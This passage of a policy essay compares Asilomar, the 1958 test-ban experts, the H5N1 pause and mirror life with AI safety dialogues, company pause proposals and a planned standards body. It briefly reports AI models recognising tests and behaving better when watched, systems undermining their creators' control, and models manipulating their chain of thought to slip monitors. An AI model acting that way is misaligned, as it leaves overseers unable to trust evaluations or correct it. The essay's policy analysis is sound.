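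The organisers also left biological weapons, ethics and the deliberate release of modified organisms off the agenda. Issues in Science and Technology's *CRISPR Democracy* argues that the scientists reduced the issue to the risks they knew best, and that the public later raised the excluded questions in the long and bitter conflict over genetically modified crops. Berg and Singer reply that the omission was deliberate, because time was short and most applications were still speculative.

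The participants probably agreed so quickly because they didn't try to settle the ethics of genetic engineering, which they could hardly have done in three and a half days. But narrowing the agenda doesn't resolve the disputes left off it. If AI experts met to discuss only rogue AI, they might agree on a test sooner, but governments with other worries would still have no reason to accept it.

### The Conference of Experts in Geneva

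In the spring of 1958, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were considering a ban on nuclear tests. Each side wanted to know whether the other could cheat, so Dwight Eisenhower and Nikita Khrushchev, the American and Soviet leaders, agreed to have scientists study the problem. The scientists were to assess only whether a control system could detect secret tests, and the governments would still decide whether to ban testing.

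The experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. According to Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, a single Western team from the United States, Britain, France and Canada faced delegations from the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania. The two sides agreed that a worldwide network of control posts was technically feasible and would be effective. On 22 August, Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year once talks on a ban began.

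Underground tests were the hardest to detect because they shake the ground much as earthquakes do. TIME's *The Atom* reports that American scientists expected seismic stations to detect underground explosions down to five kilotons, the force of 5,000 tonnes of TNT, based on a single 1.7-kiloton explosion in 1957. In October 1958, just before the talks opened, the United States held more underground tests in the Hardtack II series. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records that officials in Washington heard the new data were considerably more reliable. In January 1959, Eisenhower's science advisers announced that secret underground tests would be harder to identify than the experts in Geneva had thought.

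A fairly small error in such an estimate matters a lot. Earthquakes become roughly ten times as common with each one-point drop in magnitude, so if an explosion's signal is 0.3 points weaker than scientists assumed, about twice as many earthquakes look like it. Inspectors would then have to visit about twice as many places to rule out a secret test, and the Soviet government already suspected that inspectors would be spies.

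The Americans wanted the negotiators to take the new data into account. The Soviet side treated the experts' report as settled and for most of 1959 refused to reopen it. When scientists from the three countries met at the end of that year to discuss the data, they couldn't agree on what it meant. The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961. The treaty that the three governments signed in 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where testing continued at a rate of about one a week for thirty years.

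The scientific agreement of 1958 therefore lasted only a few months. The experts had agreed on what the evidence showed, but the governments had no agreed procedure for dealing with better evidence. They could have set up a joint panel to review new data, and decided in advance how many control posts or inspections to add if detection proved harder than expected. An American group did propose ways to strengthen the system without more staffed posts, although the State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement* warns that the group's estimates still depended on a small sample of explosions. The Soviet side had no particular reason to trust this American proposal.

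Such distrust had some basis. When American officials met to discuss the new data, they also considered how a breakdown in the talks would look to the public. One view was that a breakdown over controls would look better than one over disarmament. A revision procedure might not have saved the agreement, since the two sides also disagreed about inspections, but it would have made it harder for either side to dismiss new evidence as a trick.

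Evidence about AI will probably go out of date even faster. A treaty might allow a larger training run once models pass a certain test, and a year later researchers might find that new models can recognise the test. If the treaty doesn't state who can then change the condition, companies whose models have already passed will insist on keeping the old one. Tightening a condition is also harder than relaxing it. The NIH relaxed its rules after reassuring evidence, and almost every biologist welcomed the change, while acting on the new seismic data would have required one side to accept more inspections.

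### The pause in bird flu research

H5N1 is a type of bird flu that rarely infects people but often kills those it infects. In late 2011, two research teams were about to publish studies of viruses that could spread between mammals, and the US government asked the journals to leave out the details (Scientific American, *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research*, 2012). On 20 January 2012, the leaders of the two teams and other influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on work that could make H5N1 more transmissible. Richards counts 39 signatories in *A Call to Stop H5N1 Research*.

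The researchers wanted to give governments and organisations time to discuss the benefits and risks, and they proposed an international forum for scientists. But at first, the only condition for resuming was that 60 days had passed. Nobody had to decide anything in that time, and it ran out before governments had finished reviewing the safety of the work. The researchers extended the pause so that the reviews could continue, which in effect made the reviews a second condition for resuming.

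In October 2012, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka argued in *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended* that some countries had met this condition and others were close. Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the two teams whose work had prompted the pause, so they were not neutral judges. Their own article shows that official experts disagreed about how much containment the research needed. A Dutch commission found that an enhanced version of the second-highest level was still appropriate, while the Canadian public health agency required the highest level for viruses that spread efficiently between people. Fouchier and colleagues wanted each country to resume the research when it was ready. But a virus that escapes in a country with weaker rules can also infect people in a country with stricter ones.

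The researchers ended the pause in January 2013, a year after it began, for countries that had settled their rules. They asked colleagues in the United States, or elsewhere with American funding, to wait a little longer. The matter remained unsettled, and in October 2014, after accidents in federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding new research that was likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible. It lifted this second pause in December 2017, when it introduced a policy of reviewing individual proposals before funding them. In May 2025, President Donald Trump ordered another suspension until a new policy was ready.

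A pause meant to last two months became part of a dispute that lasted more than a decade. The scientists discussed the issue at length, but unlike the participants at Asilomar, they had no draft to vote on and no committee waiting to turn their answer into rules. They also disagreed about whether the research was worth doing, which stricter containment can't settle. Six-week or six-month pauses in AI development could also become part of long disputes if nobody decides in advance who will judge what was achieved during them.

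### Mirror life

In the current debate about mirror life, scientists have proposed not starting the work at all. Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and life on Earth mostly uses only one form of each. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, so it could spread and cause severe infections. In December 2024, a group of scientists warned against creating such organisms in the journal *Science* and published a 299-page technical report. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, several of them had wanted to create mirror organisms but changed their minds because of their own analysis.

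Scientists discussing mirror life didn't have to agree on conditions for resuming, because nobody was close to creating a mirror organism. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates that the first is perhaps ten to thirty years away. The scientists also had less to give up than AI companies do, since they want to stop only the work on organisms and keep studying mirror-image molecules, which could become useful medicines.

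Even so, this agreement is hard to turn into a rule. Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that almost everybody thinks creating mirror life is a bad idea, but preventing it is proving difficult. Somebody has to decide where useful research on mirror molecules ends and work towards a mirror organism begins. The same problem would arise if AI experts agreed never to build superintelligence, because companies would still argue about which steps lead to it.

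### How similar is frontier AI?

| Case | Main parties | Commercial stakes | Could scientists test the risk? | Who enforced the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Biologists in more than a dozen countries | Small at first, but growing | Fairly well, within a few years | Research funders, especially the NIH |
| Nuclear tests | Three rival governments | Small, but military stakes were high | Only roughly, from very few explosions | Nobody outside the three governments |
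| Bird flu | A few dozen researchers and their governments | Small | Poorly, because serious accidents are rare | The researchers, then governments and funders |
| Mirror life | Researchers in a small field | Small so far | Only indirectly | Nobody yet |
| Frontier AI | A few companies and rival governments | Very large | Partly, on weaker systems | Nobody yet at the international level |

As in these cases, a deal on frontier AI would need few parties, because only a few companies can train the most capable models. It would need fewer signatures than the Asilomar statement had supporters. But the parties are less close than the scientists at Asilomar, who belonged to one profession, read the same journals and often knew each other. American and Chinese AI experts are more like the delegations in Geneva. Geneva showed that scientists from rival countries can agree on a technical question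 within weeks, and that their governments may not stick to the answer.

AI has larger commercial stakes than any of the cases, though recombinant DNA had some. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists came together to set biosafety standards at Asilomar* (2025) claims that one of the organisers knew about a patent application for the technique and kept quiet, because the participants might have concluded that the meeting was about money. If even a pending patent could have wrecked the conference, AI companies with billions of dollars at stake will find it much harder to convince anyone that their conclusions are impartial. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, thinks his own model would fail on issues with strong economic interests and conflicts over values. He believes it worked because scientists acted before a permanent opposition had formed. AI researchers can no longer do that,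 because such an opposition already exists.

The Mint opinion piece *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* contrasts AI with mirror life and raises the possibility that the stakes in AI are too high for similar restraint. This seems at least partly right, because a biologist who gives up mirror organisms can use the same skills to work on something else, while an AI company that stops developing better models may lose its customers and investors to a rival.

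AI is partly similar in how its risks can be tested. Fredrickson points out that the experiments the scientists at Asilomar considered dangerous were the ones that would eventually show whether the danger was real. AI researchers would have the same problem under a treaty that forbids the most capable systems. But biologists could weaken a bacterium, check that it died outside the laboratory, and reasonably expect it to do the same after an accident. AI models, unlike bacteria, might behave better because they are being tested. Test results may therefore reassure AI experts less than they reassured biologists in the late 1970s, and any relaxation of limits may take longer to justify.

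Enforcement is probably the most important difference. Biologists at American universities needed public money, so the NIH could make them follow the guidelines without a new law. AI companies pay for their own research, so no funder can stop them by withholding a grant. Governments would need another means of control, such as limits on the supply of advanced chips, and would have to coordinate it across borders and have it ready before the experts finish their discussions. The Asilomar statement took effect within a day because the NIH had already set up a committee to receive it. AI experts who agreed on similar terms now would have no comparable body to send them to.

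## What have scientists agreed on at AI safety meetings?

AI scientists from China and the West have met five times since October 2023 at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and have signed a joint statement each time. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing started the series with Yoshua Bengio, who works in Montreal, and Stuart Russell, who works in California. These meetings are probably the closest thing so far to the dialogue between American and Chinese experts that Finke hopes for.

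### Oxford and Beijing

The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park near Oxford on 18–20 October 2023, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Nineteen people signed the meeting's statement, published on 31 October, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) gives the text in English and Chinese. The signatories believed that AI may pose an existential risk "in the coming decades". They wanted governments to register models above a certain level of capability and require independent audits, and developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

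The signatories also recommended defining red lines, but did not specify what they were. A system that crossed one would have to be shut down immediately, along with all its copies. They said developers of the most advanced models should demonstrate "to regulators' satisfaction", during training and before release, that their systems will not cross the lines.

In the English version of that sentence, developers "should" demonstrate this, but in the Chinese version they must prove it to regulators to get their approval, which sounds more like a licence. Russell seems to have read it strictly too, since he commented that developers who can't show that their approach is safe "cannot build or deploy their systems", but a company's lawyers could read the English version more loosely.

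The second meeting, in Beijing on 10–11 March 2024, produced IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a list of five red lines. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, took part, and the signatories included the head of the Chinese AI company Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. On the first day, the participants discussed technical and policy questions and agreed on the text. On the second day, they presented it to senior Chinese officials and company heads.

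| Subject | What no AI system should do or be able to do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Replication and improvement | Copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance | Whether one approval can cover many steps |
| Power | Act to increase its power and influence "unduly" | How much is undue |
| Weapons | "Substantially" increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction | How much help is substantial |
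| Cyberattacks | Carry out attacks on its own that cause "serious" financial losses or equivalent harm | How large a loss is serious |
| Deception | "Consistently" mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines | How often is consistently |

The signatories wrote that the "onus should be on developers to convincingly demonstrate" that their systems will not cross the lines, for example through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. Unlike the sentence from Oxford, this one does not mention regulators, so it leaves open whom the developers have to convince. Elsewhere, the signatories asked national regulators to adopt matching requirements and suggested that countries whose rules fail an international audit should lose access to global markets.

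### Venice, Shanghai and London

In Venice in September 2024, the scientists described how such a demonstration could work. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposes early-warning thresholds, levels of capability that suggest a model may be close to crossing a red line. Models below the thresholds would need only limited testing, but developers of models above them would have to submit a safety case before release, let independent auditors check it and monitor the model afterwards. The signatories added that states could require independent experts to approve the safety case "prior to further training or deployment". The signatories this time included Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic.

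This statement comes closer than any other in the series to a sufficient condition. It has the form of one, because a developer could go ahead by either staying below the thresholds or getting its safety case approved. But the signatories set no thresholds, and their standard for the safety case, that it "would convince the scientific community", is as circular as a ban that lasts until experts agree.

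The fourth meeting was in Shanghai in July 2025. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), the signatories included Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister; Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to the American company xAI; and a co-founder of the Chinese company StepFun. They demanded safety assurances from frontier developers, global red lines on behaviour that others can verify, and investment in AI that is safe by design. Much of this repeated earlier statements, but the signatories wrote with more urgency, saying that some existing systems had now shown both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them.

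At the fifth meeting, held at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026, participants drafted and signed their text, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). They concentrated on misuse. They expected that, within a year, people with very few resources would gain some cyberattack abilities that only states had before, and that biological misuse would follow. The full text, in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), asks governments and developers to jointly set thresholds for cyberattack abilities. A model that reached them would have to go through testing before release, and the developer might have to delay the release. The signatories wanted a "legal compact" on this because they did not think voluntary promises were enough. They called their measures against cyberattacks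 "necessary but not sufficient".

The statements moved, unevenly, from concern towards requirements that somebody could check. The Oxford statement already included the idea of red lines and put the burden of proof on developers. The Beijing statement added a list of red lines, Venice added a procedure for checking, and London narrowed the subject to two kinds of misuse. None of the four gives a numerical threshold or a pass mark for a test.

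This matters because AI has improved a lot since the Beijing meeting. The London signatories reported that frontier systems can find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser, and that they outperform experts with doctorates on tasks relevant to designing pathogens. These abilities are at least close to the Beijing lines on cyberattacks and weapons, yet the London statement does not mention red lines. People can therefore still disagree about whether the pathogen results show help "substantial" enough to cross the line on weapons.

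### The Singapore Consensus

A larger group of more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore on 26 April 2025 to agree on research priorities. They discussed a draft by a planning committee of eight, which revised it several times in response to written and spoken comments. The committee published *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) on 8 May. It sorts technical research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release. The contributors left policy out and stressed that technical solutions are "necessary but not sufficient" for safety.

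The participants met again on 18–19 May 2026, with people from 13 countries, and the new edition came out in July. The contributors included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, the last three of which do not appear in the 2025 list. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds a fourth area, societal resilience, because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention alone does not work. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, systems that act on their own. For example, an agent should have only the access it needs, and people should be able to interrupt it.

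The editions differ more in tone than in method. In 2025, the contributors wrote mainly about building trust in AI. In 2026, they wrote that a major AI-assisted biological attack may be possible "within months or years", and that models that recognise when they are being tested had undermined some safety evaluations.

Both editions leave thresholds undecided. In 2025, the contributors listed technical red lines and risk thresholds as a subject for future work, and suggested that competitors might benefit from sharing carefully defined ones. In 2026, they again said researchers still had to develop practical thresholds for unacceptable risk and "clear, operationalizable red lines". They also said that every policy area they covered, from cyberattacks to child safety, needed agreed risk thresholds. Companies and governments can sign this because a company that wants a high threshold and a campaigner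 who wants a low one can both support research on thresholds.

The 2026 contributors write that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful ability or behaviour, and that established methods cannot give high confidence about a model's worst-case risks. In one competition they cite, people found over 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 AI systems. The Beijing statement, however, requires developers to demonstrate convincingly that a frontier model will not cross a red line. Since tests cannot demonstrate this, developers would need a proof or some other guarantee, which nobody can give for such a model today. Taken literally, the two texts together imply that frontier development should stop for now. Neither text draws that conclusion, although several people, including Bengio, Russell and Yao, helped produce both.

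### Reports that include disagreement

A report on the state of the evidence can describe what experts disagree about, while a joint statement contains only what its signatories can accept. The countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit commissioned such a report, and its second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, appeared on 3 February 2026. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) explain that 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated someone to an advisory panel. More than 100 independent experts contributed and had full control over the content.

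Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) notes that the experts described AI's future as "deeply uncertain". They considered it plausible that progress up to 2030 would level off, slow down, continue steadily or speed up dramatically. They also reported that experts disagree about jobs. Some expect new jobs to make up for those lost, while others expect employment and wages to fall sharply. They did not have to settle this, because the report makes no specific policy recommendations, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

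This makes the report useful preparation for a dialogue on relaxation conditions, since negotiators can see which facts are in dispute before they meet. But it can't replace the dialogue, because an expert can agree that progress might level off or speed up without saying what she would require in either case.

In 2025, the United Nations General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose forty members summarise research for governments without prescribing policies. Like the International AI Safety Report, the panel can describe a dispute without resolving it. The United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* explains that the same resolution, number 79/325, also established the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss international cooperation.

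The preparations for the Global Dialogue's July 2026 meeting showed how far governments' priorities are from those of scientists. The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (helping countries acquire the skills and equipment to use AI) first, while most other groups put safety first, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The American representative talked mainly about adoption and economic growth. Even if scientists agree on a safety threshold, many governments may therefore be more interested in other goals.

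### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

In September 2025, campaigners launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly, asking governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. A year later, more than 27 heads of state and government signed a statement that AI should remain under human control. A government can support that aim without giving up any particular system.

In *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), published on 24 September, CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect welcomed the leaders' statement and urged governments to open negotiations on international thresholds and on an authority that could verify them. Since the campaigners were still asking for negotiations to begin about three months before the end of December 2026, governments are very unlikely to finish by then. The nuclear test ban talks took almost five years to produce a partial treaty, even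 though they began with an expert report already written.

The same statement calls for governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves, "until it can be done safely". Like the earlier calls for a pause, it gives a condition for lifting the limit but doesn't specify how to judge whether that condition has been met.

### What kind of agreement is it?

The main points from these texts fall into the following groups.

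| Agreed point | Where | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| AI may threaten humanity's existence | Oxford | Concern |
| Some systems already undermine control | Shanghai | Concern |
| Small groups will soon have some state-level cyberattack abilities | London | Concern |
| Systems must not cross red lines, and developers must demonstrate this | Oxford, Beijing, Venice | Necessary condition |
| Models above a threshold need a safety case before release | Venice | Necessary condition |
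| Models above a cyber threshold need testing before release | London | Necessary condition |
| Governments register models and independent auditors check them | Oxford, Venice | Procedure |
| Independent experts may have to approve further training | Venice | Procedure |
| Developers spend a third of research budgets on safety | Oxford, Beijing | Procedure |
| An international body coordinates safety authorities | Venice | Procedure |
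| Researchers work on a shared list of problems | Singapore, 2025 and 2026 | Procedure |
| Developers and users of AI agents follow ten principles | Singapore, 2026 | Procedure |

Some of these could go in another row. For instance, a treaty could make the spending rule a necessary condition by banning companies that don't follow it from training larger models. But no row contains a sufficient condition. The participants explicitly said in London and in the first Singapore document that their measures were not sufficient.

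The necessary conditions are also incomplete, because the two that depend on thresholds have no effect until somebody sets those thresholds. Suppose one expert would set the cyber threshold at the ability to break into a badly protected website, and another at the ability to shut down a power grid. Both could sign the London statement, but they would disagree about almost every frontier model released this year.

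### What the signatures prove

The organisers choose whom to invite, and many participants agreed with the main message before they arrived. Bengio, Russell and another Oxford signatory, Max Tegmark, had signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The organisers also keep inviting many of the same people. At least eleven of the nineteen Oxford signatories signed again in Venice eleven months later.

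A group like this can agree without anybody changing their mind. If only 5% of 10,000 AI researchers supported red lines, that would still be 500 people, enough to fill more than sixteen meetings of thirty with researchers who already agreed. The organisers have not published any private record of what participants thought before and after a meeting, so nobody can tell how much the discussions contributed to the agreement. A list of signatures also leaves out anyone who declined to sign, whereas the participants at Asilomar voted, so historians know about the dissent there.

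The documents also share contributors and sources. At least eight of the fourteen members of the 2026 Singapore steering committee had signed an IDAIS statement, and Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, on which both Singapore documents draw. A government that counts seven or eight international documents in favour of safety thresholds should therefore not treat them as seven or eight independent opinions.

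The organisers can reply that changing minds was never the main purpose. According to CHAI, the Oxford meeting aimed to build a shared understanding of the risks, inform talks between governments and prepare further cooperation. The participants in Singapore also hoped to "highlight points of widespread agreement". Publicising an agreement can be very useful even if people already agreed, because it turns private views into common knowledge.

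This reply is fairly strong in the case of China. For most of the five years up to 2024, it was unclear whether Chinese scientists and policymakers shared Western concerns about extreme risks from AI (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). An American official could easily assume that Chinese experts didn't care about losing control of AI and that there was no point in negotiating. That became much harder to believe after Yao and Zhang signed several statements about this danger. A Chinese official who wants to raise the subject can also cite some of the country's most respected computer scientists instead of a foreign campaign group.

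The ideas may have spread further. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation, published a framework with red lines and early-warning indicators for risks including cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, self-replication and deception. Concordia AI reports that the laboratory tested 18 advanced models against them. The framework resembles what the scientists had proposed in Beijing and Venice, and researchers from the laboratory had signed the Venice statement. But the laboratory's director had already suggested yellow and red lines in July 2024, before the Venice meeting, and Western companies had similar frameworks by then. The dialogues may have helped, but the laboratory could have got the idea elsewhere.

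It is less clear that the statements have influenced the Chinese government. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judges that the government's immediate priority has been AI innovation for economic growth, although its leaders have signalled concern about safety. The government backs the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of leading institutions, but probably mainly to take part in international discussions. Officials who met the scientists in Beijing in 2024 were enthusiastic, but this did not commit the government to anything.

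### Running the meetings differently

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, has published guidance on running international dialogues about AI safety. It covers confidentiality, the choice of participants and published readouts, which are short accounts of what a meeting discussed or agreed. Organizers could also use these choices to produce better evidence that dialogue helps.

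Confidentiality lets people say things that their employer or government would not want made public. In July 2025, experts from China, Europe, North America and elsewhere discussed how to warn one another of an AI crisis at a workshop in Shanghai. The workshop followed Chatham House rules, which let participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Company researchers need further protection, because some technical details could help a rival build more capable models or help an attacker. They can usually explain what a safety test found without revealing how the model was trained.

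Whom organisers should invite depends on their purpose. Organisers who want to reach governments should invite people whom ministers listen to, and the IDAIS organisers have done this well. To find out whether dialogue can produce agreement on sufficient conditions for continuing AI development, they would also need people who think the danger is small, and some who think that no condition available today would be enough. Such a meeting would be more likely to end without a joint statement, so organisers who need a text for a summit may hesitate to hold one.

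A readout could show how a confidential meeting changed participants' views without revealing anyone's individual answers. Participants could answer the same few questions privately before and after the meeting, and the organisers could publish only the totals. For example, a readout might report that 12 of 30 participants considered a certain test sufficient before the discussion and 19 did afterwards. Outsiders would learn more from these totals than from a statement signed by all 30 participants.

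*NeurIPS Should Lead Scientific Consensus on AI Policy*, a position paper from 2025, makes a more ambitious proposal that would involve the whole research field. It argues that researchers can produce evidence about AI and have begun to summarise it, but have no good way to form a consensus on what it means for policy. It proposes that NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, take on this task, starting with small pilots that draw on the experience of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

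The paper rejects the objection that AI researchers disagree too much, and the IPCC's example weakens that objection. IPCC scientists attach a level of confidence to each main finding, based partly on how far the evidence agrees. They can be very confident that humans are warming the planet and much less confident about rainfall in a particular region. AI researchers could do the same. They are deeply divided on the probability of catastrophe, but most might accept a narrower claim, such as that current tests cannot rule out dangerous abilities in a frontier model.

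NeurIPS would also bring in people whom the safety dialogues rarely invite. Those who want strict limits could like the result less, since most respondents in the AAAI survey opposed a pause. Many NeurIPS researchers also work for companies that would have to obey the limits, so the organisers would have to publish conflicts of interest and probably count industry and university votes separately. But if such a broad group accepted a particular threshold, that would give a government much better evidence of scientific agreement than a sixth statement by many of the same people.

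## Can the AI companies agree on shared safety thresholds?

The heads of AI companies can stop a training run themselves, unlike most scientists who sign joint statements on AI. During 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind came to agree publicly that development may have to slow down, but they have agreed on much less about what would end a slowdown.

### From June to November 2026

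On 4 June, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The company disclosed that its model Claude was now writing more than 80% of the company's code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight.

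On 28 July, employees of several rival companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which had more than 1,200 signatures a day later. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist were among those who signed. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research, but they did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted the option of a pause but were not calling for one.

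Pachocki (2026) went further in *An Alien Mind* on 6 September, writing that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He wanted companies' own safety policies to become "widely mandated safety bars for continued development", enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies. By 11 September, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had talked to his staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

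The next day Amodei published an essay with a three-part plan. Companies would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, leading developers would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Altman called the first part a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also backed the essay, although Hassabis added that the details needed working through.

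The details include the terms for going on.

| Date | Who | What they want | When development may go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 June | Anthropic | A coordinated way to pause | Not specified |
| 28 July | Employees of several companies | Tools for slowing down | Not specified |
| 6 September | Pachocki | Voluntary slowdowns, then mandatory safety bars | Once developers meet the bars, which are still to be set |
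| 12 September | Amodei | Common safety standards and limits on speed | At any time, but within a speed limit still to be set |
| 30 November | Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI | Limits on how far AI surpasses people | Once developers show "sufficient safeguards" at each capability threshold |

Pachocki hopes for voluntary slowdowns "until shared safety bars are established". Read literally, this means the slowdowns would end once companies agreed on any bars, even very low ones. Under Amodei's speed limit, development would never stop, so no one would have to decide when to resume it, but companies would still have to agree on the limit.

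### Monitorability and perplexity

OpenAI's proposal of 30 November, *People must remain in control of the future*, comes closest to stating a sufficient condition. Altman and Brockman don't define "sufficient safeguards", but they suggest that the criteria for passing the first threshold should focus on monitorability, or how well people can tell what a model is doing and why.

Pachocki says OpenAI monitors its models mainly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The company avoids training on that reasoning so that the model has no incentive to hide anything there. He reports that this method is becoming less reliable because models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which developers do have to supervise. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and at solving problems without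 writing any. A condition based on monitorability would therefore become harder to meet with each generation of models, unless research on monitoring catches up.

Companies could measure monitorability by making a model misbehave in known ways and counting how often the monitors detect it. They would then have to agree on a pass mark. Suppose monitors catch 99% of harmful actions, a model attempts one in every million actions, and a company runs a billion actions a month. The model would attempt 1,000 harmful actions, and the monitors would miss ten. Whether that is acceptable depends on how harmful those ten are, so a company that expects minor rule-breaking will choose a lower pass mark than one that expects an escape.

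The companies would also need a common scale for the thresholds, and OpenAI proposes using perplexity alongside other tests. Pachocki concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The scores are hard to compare partly because companies' software divides text into different pieces. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives to the pieces. If two models both give a phrase a probability of 1/64, but one company's software divides the phrase into two pieces and the other's into three, the perplexities are 8 and 4, although the models predict the phrase equally well.

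Companies could fix this by scoring the same texts per character. The second problem is more serious, because a company could stay within a perplexity limit and still make its model much more capable by letting it reason longer. InfoCom also notes that OpenAI's published scores come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

### The planned standards authority

OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. The body is tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

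The companies first wanted a body with federal oversight. The White House drafted an executive order for one, but the effort stalled after Meta head Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, publicly opposed it, according to 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved. The government thus made agreement through dialogue a first step towards regulation.

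A working group of the three companies has discussed candidates for the top posts, including Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under Joe Biden; and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, the head of METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. The group had reportedly not yet approached everyone on the list.

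SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, explain how companies should keep their voluntary promises, and certify auditors. Its standards would also determine which models need assessment. The group has not decided who would belong to SAFA or whether SAFA should test models itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some members of the group think the center has too few resources.

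These plans concern models that a company has already trained and wants to release. They do not cover whether a company may train a more capable model, which a treaty on continuing development would have to settle. SAFA could still help indirectly, because such a treaty would need qualified auditors and an agreed list of what companies must report.

The companies modeled SAFA on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. FINRA can fine or expel a firm, and expulsion is a serious penalty because the law requires most brokers to belong. Without a similar law, expulsion from SAFA would be a weaker penalty, and a company that disliked a ruling could leave. SAFA's enforcement powers were still undecided in late September, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

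SAFA had apparently not launched by early December 2026. Reports that treat it as an existing body seem to rest on the September plan, but no launch announcement had followed. In their 30 November text, Altman and Brockman were still proposing principles for shared standards and did not mention SAFA.

### How OpenAI ended its own pauses

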